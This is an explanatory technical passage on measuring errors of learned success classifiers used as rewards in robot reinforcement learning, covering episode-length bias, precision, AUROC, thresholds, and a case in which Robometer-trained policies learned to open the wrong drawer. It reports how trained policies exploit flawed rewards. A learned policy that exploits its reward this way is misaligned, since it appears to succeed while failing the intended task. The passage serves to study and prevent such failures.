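Giving every episode the same length stops the policy from controlling how many rewards it collects. Chirra and colleagues used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps for their robot tasks, which they describe as consistent with earlier work. They let episode length vary in the games because fixing it made performance significantly worse. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, has a warning headed "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful", which explains that an episode usually ends because of success or failure, so the rule for ending it already contains information about the task.

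Recent theory often makes assumptions that avoid the problem. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) assumes episodes of a fixed length, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves its results for finite-horizon episodes. These guarantees do not cover code that stops adding up rewards when the agent falls over.

Other current methods, like DAC, learn the value of an episode's end. *LS-IQ* (2023) describes a method that learns the total future reward of each action directly, without a separate discriminator. It reports that an earlier method, IQ-Learn, kept the agent from reaching its goal consistently because it assumed that this total is zero after the end. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ's treatment of endings to train drones for fast flight with a camera.

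### Testing the formula with a constant D

A constant D contains no information about the expert, so any preference that remains comes from the formula and the treatment of endings. An engineer can check this before training:

1. Replace D with a constant, such as 0.3, 0.5 and then 0.7.
2. Calculate the total reward for every episode length that the policy could produce, with the same discount and the same value after the end as in the training code.
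3. Compare the length that earns most with the lengths of successful and failed episodes.

A preference for short episodes may be harmless if only success can end an episode, as in the empty room, but it is dangerous if the agent can also end the episode by dropping the book.

The calculation can miss mistakes in the code, so training a policy on the constant reward is also useful. That policy's score is the baseline that a policy trained on the learned reward has to beat. On Hopper, for example, a policy that reaches a third of the expert's reward is no evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

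*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides a small ready-made test of the code. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or end the episode early by moving to a third. In one version every step has a true reward of +1, so the agent should continue, and in the other every step has a true reward of −1, so it should stop. The demonstrations show the best behaviour in each case. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random behaviour in the second, while a third implementation did the reverse. A researcher who tried only one version could have concluded that any of these implementations was perfect or useless, depending on the version.

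Classification metrics cannot detect this bias, because they compare D with the labels before the formula turns D into a reward. A discriminator's accuracy and AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure) are the same whether the policy receives −log(1 − D) and loops or receives log D and ends the episode early. Calculating AUROC from the rewards of individual steps would not help, because all three formulas put the steps in the same order. Adding 1 to every step's reward also preserves that order, but without discounting it adds 20 to the return of a 20-step episode and 1,000 to that of a 1,000-step episode.

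## Measuring false positives and false negatives

Comparing the classifier's judgements with true outcomes cannot reveal a fault in the reward formula, but it does measure how often the classifier misjudges a rollout. An engineer can do this before training in five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a success before looking at any scores.
2. Run the starting policy in the conditions it will train in, and keep every rollout.
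3. Have someone label each rollout as a success, a failure or unclear, without seeing its score.
4. Score the same rollouts with the classifier, using the same camera views, code and cut-off as in training.
5. Count false positives and false negatives separately, and repeat the count for each common kind of failure.

### Labelling the rollouts

The definition of success has to settle borderline cases. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method that improves robot policies with a learned simulator, counts a block as stacked only if it rests on the other block and the stack stays upright for a short time. A block that topples when the robot lets go is therefore a failure, even if one camera frame shows a perfect stack.

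In a simulator, code can read the outcome directly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A run succeeds if that drawer opens at least 54 mm. The code reads this from the simulated joints, while the reward models receive only images, so the success labels are independent of the reward. A run that also opens a wrong drawer still counts as a success, so they count wrong openings separately.

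Such code can also produce false positives. In *ManipScope* (2026), a test suite for robot manipulation, the built-in success check for a bell task depends on how close the robot gets to the bell, so a run can pass even if the robot doesn't apply enough force. Watching a sample of passing runs is an easy safeguard.

Human labellers have a different problem, which is that a video may not show whether the robot succeeded. For *RoboJev*, a success detector for robot videos, Chen (2026) had one person label 200 clips from public collections, and 65 were unclear. The detector was right on 126 of the other 135 (93.3%). Its accuracy on all 200 could be anywhere from 63% to 95.5%, depending on what happened in the unclear clips. Extra camera views for the labeller would narrow that range, and a second labeller would show how often people disagree.

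### Which rollouts to use

The starting policy's rollouts matter most because training begins by making some of them more common and others rarer. Luo and colleagues apply this to training with a KL penalty, which keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy. With this penalty, a kind of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the rollouts it can replace. The first failures that training can reinforce are therefore those the starting policy already makes.

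Policies may fail in different ways or at different rates. In *SAFECAST* (2026), a study of failure detection, two robot policies each made 2,406 attempts on the same test suite. One succeeded in 64.3% of them and the other in 28.8%. Rollouts from the starting policy also become outdated as the policy learns, so the engineer has to label new samples during training.

Each rollout should count once, with its frame scores combined as they were in training. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes a classifier that slides a short window along the video and declares success at the first window above the threshold. If it wrongly accepts 1% of windows and these errors are independent, it would accept about 39% of failed rollouts that have 50 windows each. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the real figure would usually be lower, but the error rate per window would still be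 a poor guide to the error rate per rollout.

### The error rates in one example

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts to put a book on a shelf and succeeds in 20. The classifier accepts 18 of the successes and 49 of the failures. A confusion matrix sets out the four counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The usual rates are different fractions of these counts. The last column gives the results for a useless classifier that rejects everything.

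| Measure | Calculation | Result | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (18 + 931) / 1,000 | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| False-positive rate | 49 / 980 | 5.0% | 0% |
| False-negative rate | 2 / 20 | 10.0% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | (90% + 95%) / 2 | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 18 / 67 | 26.9% | undefined |

Accuracy, the share of correct judgements, favours the useless classifier here because almost every rollout is a failure. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of successes accepted (recall) and the share of failures rejected. But the average doesn't show which error is more common. A classifier that accepts every success and 15% of failures would also score 92.5%, but would accept 147 failures instead of 49.

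Precision is the share of accepted rollouts that are true successes. At 27%, almost three out of four rewarded rollouts are failures, despite a false-positive rate of only 5%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, a system for judging software agents that operate computers and phones, write precision as

pρ / (pρ + (1 − p)α)

where p is the policy's success rate, ρ is recall and α is the false-positive rate. With ρ = 0.90 and α = 0.05, precision rises from 27% to 67% when the policy succeeds 10% of the time, and to 95% when it succeeds half the time. The classifier has not changed at all.

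Precision on a balanced test set overstates a classifier's precision on a weak policy, because fewer of that policy's runs succeed. Li and colleagues built a test set of 700 successes and 709 failures. When Gemini 3 Flash judged each run from its last two frames, its precision was 89.8% and its recall 63.0%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. With the same error rates and a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, precision would be about 50%.

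Labelling only the accepted rollouts gives precision but not the false-positive or false-negative rate. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines 500 simulated runs of each of two tasks, all flagged as successes. Of these, 238 runs of a transfer task (47.6%) and 159 runs of an insertion task (31.8%) were failures. The paper calls these percentages false-success rates. They equal one minus precision, and converting them to false-positive rates requires knowing how many failures were not flagged.

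The two terms can also swap meanings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats failure as the positive class because its detectors flag failures. A false positive there is a false alarm during a successful run, which is a false negative in the terms used here. Comparing published rates requires checking both the denominator and which class is positive.

### Rewards without a threshold

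All these rates depend on a cut-off. They suit a reward that is 1 for an accepted rollout and 0 for a rejected one, as long as the test uses the same cut-off as training. If the policy receives a continuous score, it can gain reward without crossing the cut-off. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses "false positive" for any behaviour with a wrongly high predicted reward.

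AUROC measures how often a classifier scores a success above a failure, so it needs no threshold. Suppose two successes score 0.9 and 0.6, and three failures score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. The share of successes in the test set does not affect AUROC, apart from sampling noise. If every score is 0 or 1 and a tie counts as half a pair, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

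AUROC can be high even when a classifier makes the errors that a policy would exploit. In the same set of 20 successes and 980 failures, suppose 49 failures score 0.99, all the successes score 0.90 and the other failures score 0.10. AUROC is then 0.95, even though the 49 highest-scoring rollouts are all failures. Calculating AUROC separately for each kind of failure would expose the problem.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed success rates, so that about 80% of rollouts with D near 0.8 succeed. The expected calibration error is the average gap between mean score and success rate across groups of rollouts with similar scores, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between D and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so it reflects ranking as well as calibration. Lower values are better for both measures.

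A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless as a reward. If D is 0.02 for all 1,000 rollouts, the calibration error is zero because 2% of them succeed, but the policy learns nothing from a constant reward. Small calibration errors can also change the reward a lot. Raising D from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the calibration error by at most 0.009 but raises the reward −log(1 − D) from 4.6 to 6.9.

A change in the success rate also disturbs calibration. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a training set with equal numbers of successes and failures, and each class looks the same during policy training as it did in that set. If only 2% of rollouts succeed, the odds of success at D = 0.9 fall from 9 to 9 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.18, so only about 16% of rollouts with that score would be successes.

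The signed reward error is the learned reward minus the true outcome. A positive average means that the classifier is biased towards acceptance. In the bookshelf example, the average reward is 0.067 and the true success rate is 0.020, so the average error is +0.047. This measure works for both thresholded and continuous rewards, provided they are on the same scale as the outcome.

False positives and false negatives can cancel in the average signed error. If a classifier accepts 5% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, the average is zero when a third of the rollouts succeed. Averaging the error separately over successes and over each kind of failure avoids this.

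*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports the signed difference between average reward and true accuracy throughout training. A small language model answered questions, and an answer key showed whether each of the 25,600 answers in a run was correct. The average reward never exceeded the true accuracy, and the gap stayed flat. This is good evidence that the policy did not exploit the reward on a large scale, though an average cannot rule out exploitation on a few kinds of question.

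### How many rollouts to label

If a classifier accepts none of 100 failures, its false-positive rate could still be about 3%. With a true rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no false positives would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. In general, the highest rate compatible with none out of n at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 failures and no false positives, the limit is about 1%, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000.

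When there are some errors, a Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a robot that succeeded in 28 of 50 trials, a rate of 56% with a 95% interval of 42% to 69%. In the bookshelf example, the interval is 3.8% to 6.5% for the false-positive rate and 3% to 30% for the false-negative rate. The false-negative rate is still very uncertain after a thousand labels because only 20 of the rollouts were successes.

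Adding successes from a stronger policy would narrow that interval, but only if they look like the successes of the policy in training. Extra examples from one class leave the two error rates undistorted, since each is calculated from a single class, but they distort precision, which should then be recalculated from the starting policy's real success rate.

The 3/n rule applies separately to each kind of failure. Among 300 random failures, a kind that makes up 1% appears about three times, and three correct rejections are consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 63% for that kind. Staging 100 such failures takes much less work than collecting 10,000 random failures to find them. The rule also assumes independent rollouts, so 100 failures from one starting position, or 100 frames of one failure, provide less information than 100 independent failures.

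### How success detectors report their errors

Chen reports results for several kinds of test data:

| Rollouts | Number | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same robot model as in training | 268 | 0.993 | 95.2% | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Laboratories and robots not in training | 459 | 0.890 | 78.2% | 0.148 | 0.162 |

The detector is a fine-tuned vision-language model. On unfamiliar robots, its scores were often lower than the real success rate, and fine-tuning gave no clear benefit, since the original model had an AUROC of 0.900 there. Chen recommends labelling examples from a new setting before choosing a threshold for it.

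The balanced accuracy of 78.2% means that the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 43.6%, but the two rates are not reported separately. They are the most important missing numbers for someone who wants to use the detector as a reward. Chen publishes every prediction, so a reader can calculate them. Chen says that people had looked at the test sets while developing the detector, which may make the results somewhat optimistic. Chen has not yet measured how well a policy learns from the scores.

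The same report shows why AUROC and balanced accuracy should be reported together. Robometer-4B's AUROC was 0.777 on the familiar robot and 0.818 on the unfamiliar ones, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.7% to 59.8%. It ranked rollouts slightly better on the unfamiliar robots, so the fixed threshold of 0.5 was probably wrong for them.

*Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for long robot tasks, also reports both measures. Its balanced accuracy is the best found by cross-validation across several threshold settings, so a user who has to fix the threshold in advance may get lower accuracy.

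Error rates can also depend on task length. In one test in *OSReward* (2026), which evaluates judges of computer-use agents, 88% of the errors were false positives. The false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% beyond 16 steps, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that a long task was complete. A policy that learns to take more steps would therefore have a larger share of its failures judged as successes.

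### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In *VLAW*, Guo and colleagues raised it for the vision-language model that selects successful runs, because the model output "yes" too often when asked directly whether a run had succeeded. They accepted a run only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeded 0.8, and compared this rule with the direct answer on 40 runs that they had labelled by hand.

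With the direct answer, the confusion matrix was

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 15 | 7 |
| Failures | 8 | 10 |

With the threshold of 0.8, it was

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 10 | 12 |
| Failures | 2 | 16 |

The false-positive rate fell from 44% to 11%, and precision rose from 65% to 83%. But the classifier also rejected five more successes, which raised the false-negative rate from 32% to 55%. Because there were only 18 failures, the new false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 33%.

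Rejecting some successful runs was acceptable in *VLAW* because the learned simulator could generate more and the policy learned only from accepted runs. Over two rounds of training, the average success rate on five tasks rose from 46% to 87%. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy with the direct answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed.

To choose a threshold from costs, let c⁺ be the cost of a false positive and c⁻ the cost of a false negative. If a rollout has probability p of being a success, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c⁺ and rejecting it costs pc⁻. Accepting is cheaper when

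p > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)

A threshold of 0.8 is therefore right for a calibrated classifier if a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative. If the scores are not calibrated, the engineer can try several thresholds on labelled rollouts and pick the one with the lowest total loss. For the 40 *VLAW* runs, the total loss is 8c⁺ + 7c⁻ with the direct answer and 2c⁺ + 12c⁻ with the threshold. The threshold gives the lower loss whenever a false positive is more than 5/6 as bad as a false negative.

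That break-even point rises as the policy improves. If both error rates stayed the same, the stricter rule would be worthwhile for a policy with a 22% success rate, which the original policy had at drawing a circle, as long as a false positive was more than 0.19 times as harmful as a false negative. At the final average success rate of 87%, a false positive would have to be about 4.5 times as harmful. A strict threshold therefore makes most sense early in training, provided that enough successes still pass.

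J, from Gupta and Joshi's formula, equals recall minus the false-positive rate, and using it as a criterion doesn't require specifying how harmful each type of error is. Li and colleagues point out that a stricter threshold raises J if it lowers the false-positive rate by more percentage points than it lowers recall. In *VLAW*, a stricter threshold raised J from 24 to 34 points.

A change that raises precision can still slow learning. Suppose a stricter threshold in the bookshelf example cut recall from 90% to 50% and the false positive rate from 5% to 1%. Precision would rise from 27% to 51%, but J would fall from 85 to 49 points, so the policy would learn more slowly.

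Both methods treat all failures alike, but a policy trained on the reward can learn to repeat the failures that the classifier accepts. When Luo and colleagues tested Robometer on the drawer task with a published threshold of 0.6, it accepted 73% of successes and 89% of the failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. If failures score as high as successes, raising the threshold is unlikely to help, and the classifier needs better training examples or more informative camera views.

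Some methods set the threshold from successes alone. Huang and colleagues choose it so that a fixed share of known successes passes, and Schaffer and colleagues propose doing the same with demonstrations held out from training. This controls the false-negative rate for similar successes but does not limit false positives. Schaffer and colleagues would therefore measure the false-positive rate afterwards on separate failures, including ones where the object is still held above the container or has been placed beside it. They have not yet trained a policy with this reward.

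The successes must also be ones the classifier was not trained on. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, the researchers had only 10 expert demonstrations and used them both to train the classifier and to choose a threshold of 0.9. The classifier overfitted to the demonstrations and rejected nearly all of the policy's rollouts, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5 for reinforcement learning. This restored a reward signal, but without other labelled rollouts they could not tell how many failures the new threshold would accept.

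## Why high classification accuracy is not enough

A classifier can make few errors on carefully labelled rollouts and still be a bad reward. The test rollouts come from the policy before training, and training changes what the policy does. The overall error rate can also be low even if the classifier accepts most failures of one rare kind. And the policy learns from the size of each score, which accuracy and AUROC mostly don't measure.

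### Behaviour that the test set lacks

Early evidence that an accurate reward can fail on new behaviour came from rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained networks on pairs of simulated robot runs. A label marked the better run in each pair, and the network learned to give that run the higher total reward. Its test accuracy was the share of new pairs it ordered correctly. The labels came from a known true reward, which the researchers also used to judge the trained policies.

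| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These results come from a flawed learned reward, not from weak policy training. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, it earned 277, compared with 124 for the other policy.

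In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front in most of the recorded runs, so both the distance to the mouth and the signed difference between the two positions shrink. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the policy learned to bring the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

Tien and colleagues use the term causal confusion for a learned reward that depends on a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the data but does not make the behaviour good. A test set from the same source contains the same correlation, so the reward still classifies it accurately. In the reaching task, the learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below an arm at the target. But the policy then learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast, which the reward scored above reaching the target.

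Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, improved the reaching policy greatly but raised test accuracy only slightly. Some reward networks with test accuracy above 99% still produced bad policies. The experiments used simulated preferences and three training runs per task, so the effect may differ in size for a classifier trained on demonstrations. The mechanism should carry over, since it requires only that the training and test data come from the same source.

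### Opening the wrong drawer

A reward can also fail on behaviour that the test set does contain. Luo and colleagues found such a case with Robometer, a vision-language model trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people. For each video frame, Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success. It also predicts which of two videos shows the task done better, which allowed its developers to use failed runs without labelling the progress in each frame. To train the success estimate, they labelled the last frame of a demonstration as a success and the earlier frames as not yet successful.

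Robometer is one of the stronger reward models available. In *Robometer*'s experiments, training a real robot arm with it raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it raised the rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement.

In the simulated drawer task of *CriticHack*, the target is the middle drawer, and the upper drawer starts partly open. A run counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further without completing the task. All remaining failures count as "other", and in most of them the robot achieves little. Of 512 test runs with the starting policy, 17.2% succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures.

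The researchers then trained this policy with several rewards. Robometer's reward was its success probability at the last of eight video frames. RoboReward-8B's was its average predicted score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the control, the simulator supplied the true completion, which is how far the middle drawer ended up open as a fraction of the required 54 mm. Every training run used 5,040 episodes and the same algorithm. The table gives average changes in percentage points:

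| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would miss the second change and conclude that training was going well. Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer training runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. In the control runs, the change ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. Since the policy, task and algorithm were the same, the reward must have caused the difference.

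Robometer's developers recommend a different formula, which rewards progress, penalizes each step and stops when the success probability passes 0.6. Luo and colleagues also tested this formula and found that success rose by 5.7 points but wrong-object failures rose by 11.1, so the problem does not come from using the success probability as the only reward.

They also ran the policies on a real Franka robot arm with a matching cabinet, without any further training. Each row covers 120 trials, and the two trained rows combine three training runs each:

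| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The wrong-object rates of the two trained groups differ by 14.2 points (95% interval 4 to 25), so the effect transfers to real hardware, although its size there is uncertain. The success rates are too close to tell apart.

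### How a good average hides a bad comparison

Before training, Robometer seemed to separate successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's runs. But its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures alone was only 0.539, hardly better than chance.

Both figures can be right because AUROC is an average over pairs. The 512 runs contain 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Each success forms a pair with each failure, so wrong-object failures appear in 72 of every 424 pairs, or 17%. The overall AUROC is therefore

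0.17 × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + 0.83 × (AUROC against other failures)

Putting in the known values gives

0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × x

and so x = 0.914. Robometer easily ranks successes above runs in which little happened, and there are nearly five times as many of those. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. If every success had outscored every wrong-object failure, it would have been 0.93. The comparison that matters most can thus move the overall figure by only 17 points, from the worst possible result to the best.

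A second drawer experiment came closer to the worst case. It used a different cabinet layout and started from a policy that earlier training had exposed to both reward models. Over about 21,000 runs from before, during and after training, Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.813, but its AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so it usually scored the wrong drawer above the right one. Of its 16 highest-scoring runs, 13 were wrong-object failures.

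To find the cause, Luo and colleagues kept the images and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average score for every kind of run fell below 0.02, so the instruction does affect Robometer's output. But with "open the top drawer", runs that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while runs that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer detects that a drawer is opening, but not whether it is the one named in the instruction. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

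Robometer's training data included mismatched instructions, but they did not prevent this, probably because most came from quite different tasks. A model can reject those without telling one drawer from another. The researchers recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Why both outcomes grow

Robometer scored successes slightly above wrong-object failures, so one might expect training to replace the failures with successes. The formula for training with a KL penalty shows why both can grow. Such training maximises

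average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting policy and KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained policy's rollouts. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another must not change the total. This means that r − β log(π/π₀) has to be the same for every rollout, where r is the rollout's reward. Solving for π gives

π = π₀ × exp(r/β) / Z

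where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of each rollout by a factor that grows with its reward.

If β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of any kind of outcome is then multiplied by about

(1 + mean reward of that outcome/β) / (1 + mean reward of all rollouts/β)

which is more than 1 whenever the outcome's mean reward exceeds the overall mean. An outcome doesn't have to outscore successes to become more common. It only has to outscore the average of the rollouts it competes with, meaning those whose place it can take.

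On the drawer task, the mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. For a rough calculation with β = 0.5, we can treat every rollout as if it earned the mean of its kind:

| Outcome | Share before | Mean reward | exp(r/0.5) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
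| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 2.08. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. If wrong-object failures had also received a reward of 0.18, their share would have shrunk to 11%.

After real training with Robometer, the shares were 27%, 25% and 48%. The match is close, but β = 0.5 is only an illustrative choice. The real training also limited the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty, and it can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which reweighting cannot. With the true completion reward, for instance, Luo and colleagues calculated that wrong-object failures should fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9, a change within the margin of error.

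As β gets smaller, the highest-scoring rollouts count for more and mean scores count for less. If failures hold the top scores, training with a small β will turn successes into failures. In separate experiments, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each of which produces different behavior. With one training algorithm and Robometer as the reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 episodes in one run and from 14 to 53 in another. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, so the success rate would have revealed the problem here.

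### Scores in the right order but too close together

The size of the scores also determines how fast a policy learns. Suppose a classifier gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.50, so its AUROC is 1. With β = 0.5 and the drawer policy's starting success rate of 17.2%, the formula gives a final success rate of 17.5%. If the classifier instead gives every success 1 and every failure 0, its AUROC is still 1, but the formula gives a final success rate of 61%.

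Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They proved that when reward variance is low, the true reward can rise only slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks outputs. Reward variance is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean over the current policy's own outputs. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer.

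Their experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a strong existing reward model replaced human judgement as the true reward. One reward ranked all outputs correctly but reduced the gaps between them. Five learned rewards ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's output pairs correctly but had about three to six times the variance. The true reward improved significantly more slowly when the policy was trained with the perfectly ranked reward than with less accurate ones. Across the six rewards, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of rewards, because the researchers built one of the six to be accurate and slow.

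Razin and colleagues first put all rewards on the same scale, because multiplying a reward by ten would raise its variance without adding information. The variance then depends on how much the reward differs between the outputs that a given policy tends to produce. A classifier may separate finished from unfinished tasks perfectly and still give all unfinished ones the same score. Such a classifier would work well for a policy that succeeds half the time but give almost no signal to one that never finishes.

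An experiment in *Robometer* points the same way for robots. The researchers trained three versions of the model on simulated tasks and measured whether progress estimates rose steadily during successful videos. They also measured the gap between the final rewards of successes and failures:

| Training of the reward model | Correlation of progress with time | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
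| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Also with failed runs | 0.98 | 0.46 |

The first measure is nearly the same across versions, while the gap quadruples. On two new tasks, policies learned fastest with the version that had the largest gap. That version also ranked failed and successful runs more accurately, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the gap.

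### Predicting the failure before training

The growth rule needs only the starting policy's rollouts, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions in advance. They used a second simulated task, in which the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, lies nearby. In a wrong-object failure, the robot stacks the decoy instead.

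The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked either cube equally often, and it chose a cube mainly by position. Stacking the decoy therefore takes the place of stacking the target, so the fair comparison is with successful stacks and not with all runs. Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes taken from the second of two positions. That led to different predictions for different placements:

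| Target's position and decoy | Mean reward, decoy stacked | Mean reward, target stacked | Prediction | Decoy stacked before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | More common | 20% → 69% |
| Second, near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | Not more common | 18% → 0% |
| First, near-red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | Not more common | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. Training on true success instead of Robometer's score eliminated wrong-object stacks in the first placement too. The setups in the first two rows differ only in the cubes' positions, so a single accuracy figure for Robometer could not have predicted both results.

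The researchers turned the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test conditions.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward that will be used in training.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with the mean of the runs they can replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

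The check takes 120 to 512 runs, while training once takes 5,040. In the starting policy's videos from the real arm, wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 across all runs, so the check would have given a warning there too.

The rule's prediction was right in all nine studies in which the researchers applied it to full policy training. In the five studies where the rule gave a warning, training on the learned reward led to 5 to 69 points more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward. In the other four, it led to no more. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. This is a strong record for such a simple rule, but the studies are far from independent because they share two tasks, a few starting policies and mostly one reward model.

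The fourth step also requires judgement, because an engineer who misjudges which outcomes compete can get the wrong answer from correct measurements. In the last stacking placement, considering the near-red decoy alone would have triggered a warning, because stacking it earned 0.67, more than stacking the target. The prediction was right only because the researchers realised that the policy chooses one position for both decoy colours, and so combined the two colours' rewards.

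The check deals with averages and the size of scores, but not with new behaviour. It covers only failures that the starting policy already makes and that someone has labelled separately. For example, it would not detect that a policy has learned to spin the robot's arm if the starting policy never did so.

### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Training more gently does not solve the problem. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so a stricter limit would only have reduced the gain in successes and failures together. Luo and colleagues changed the images that Robometer scores instead:

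1. After a run, restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames.
2. Put every object that the instruction does not name back where it started.
3. Render the frames again and give them to Robometer with the same instruction.

If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed. With these images, the mean reward on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. The overall mean became 0.27, so the check no longer gave a warning.

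Training on the new reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on true completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the real arm, the new drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original reward.

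Two control experiments support the explanation. Rendering the images again without moving any objects back did not help, so the improvement comes from moving them back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, reduced drawer successes from 88 to 25 of 512 runs. Nearly all successful runs had nudged another drawer slightly, so they earned no reward under this rule.

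The repair needs no labels or new reward model, but it needs a simulator that can restore and change past states. It also works only if moving objects the instruction doesn't name never contributes to the task. If the instruction says to put a carrot in a pot and the robot first has to remove the lid, the reset would put the lid back on the pot in the image. The repair also doesn't correct errors about the named object, such as when a drawer looks more open than it is.

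*CriticHack* is an October 2026 preprint about two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The real-robot trials cover only the drawer. Its evidence that Robometer increased wrong-object failures is strong, because the effect appeared in every training run from the first starting policy and disappeared in the control. In the experiments with the selector, which also included another reward model, wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs. It is not yet known how common such failures are in other tasks.

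### What accuracy is still good for

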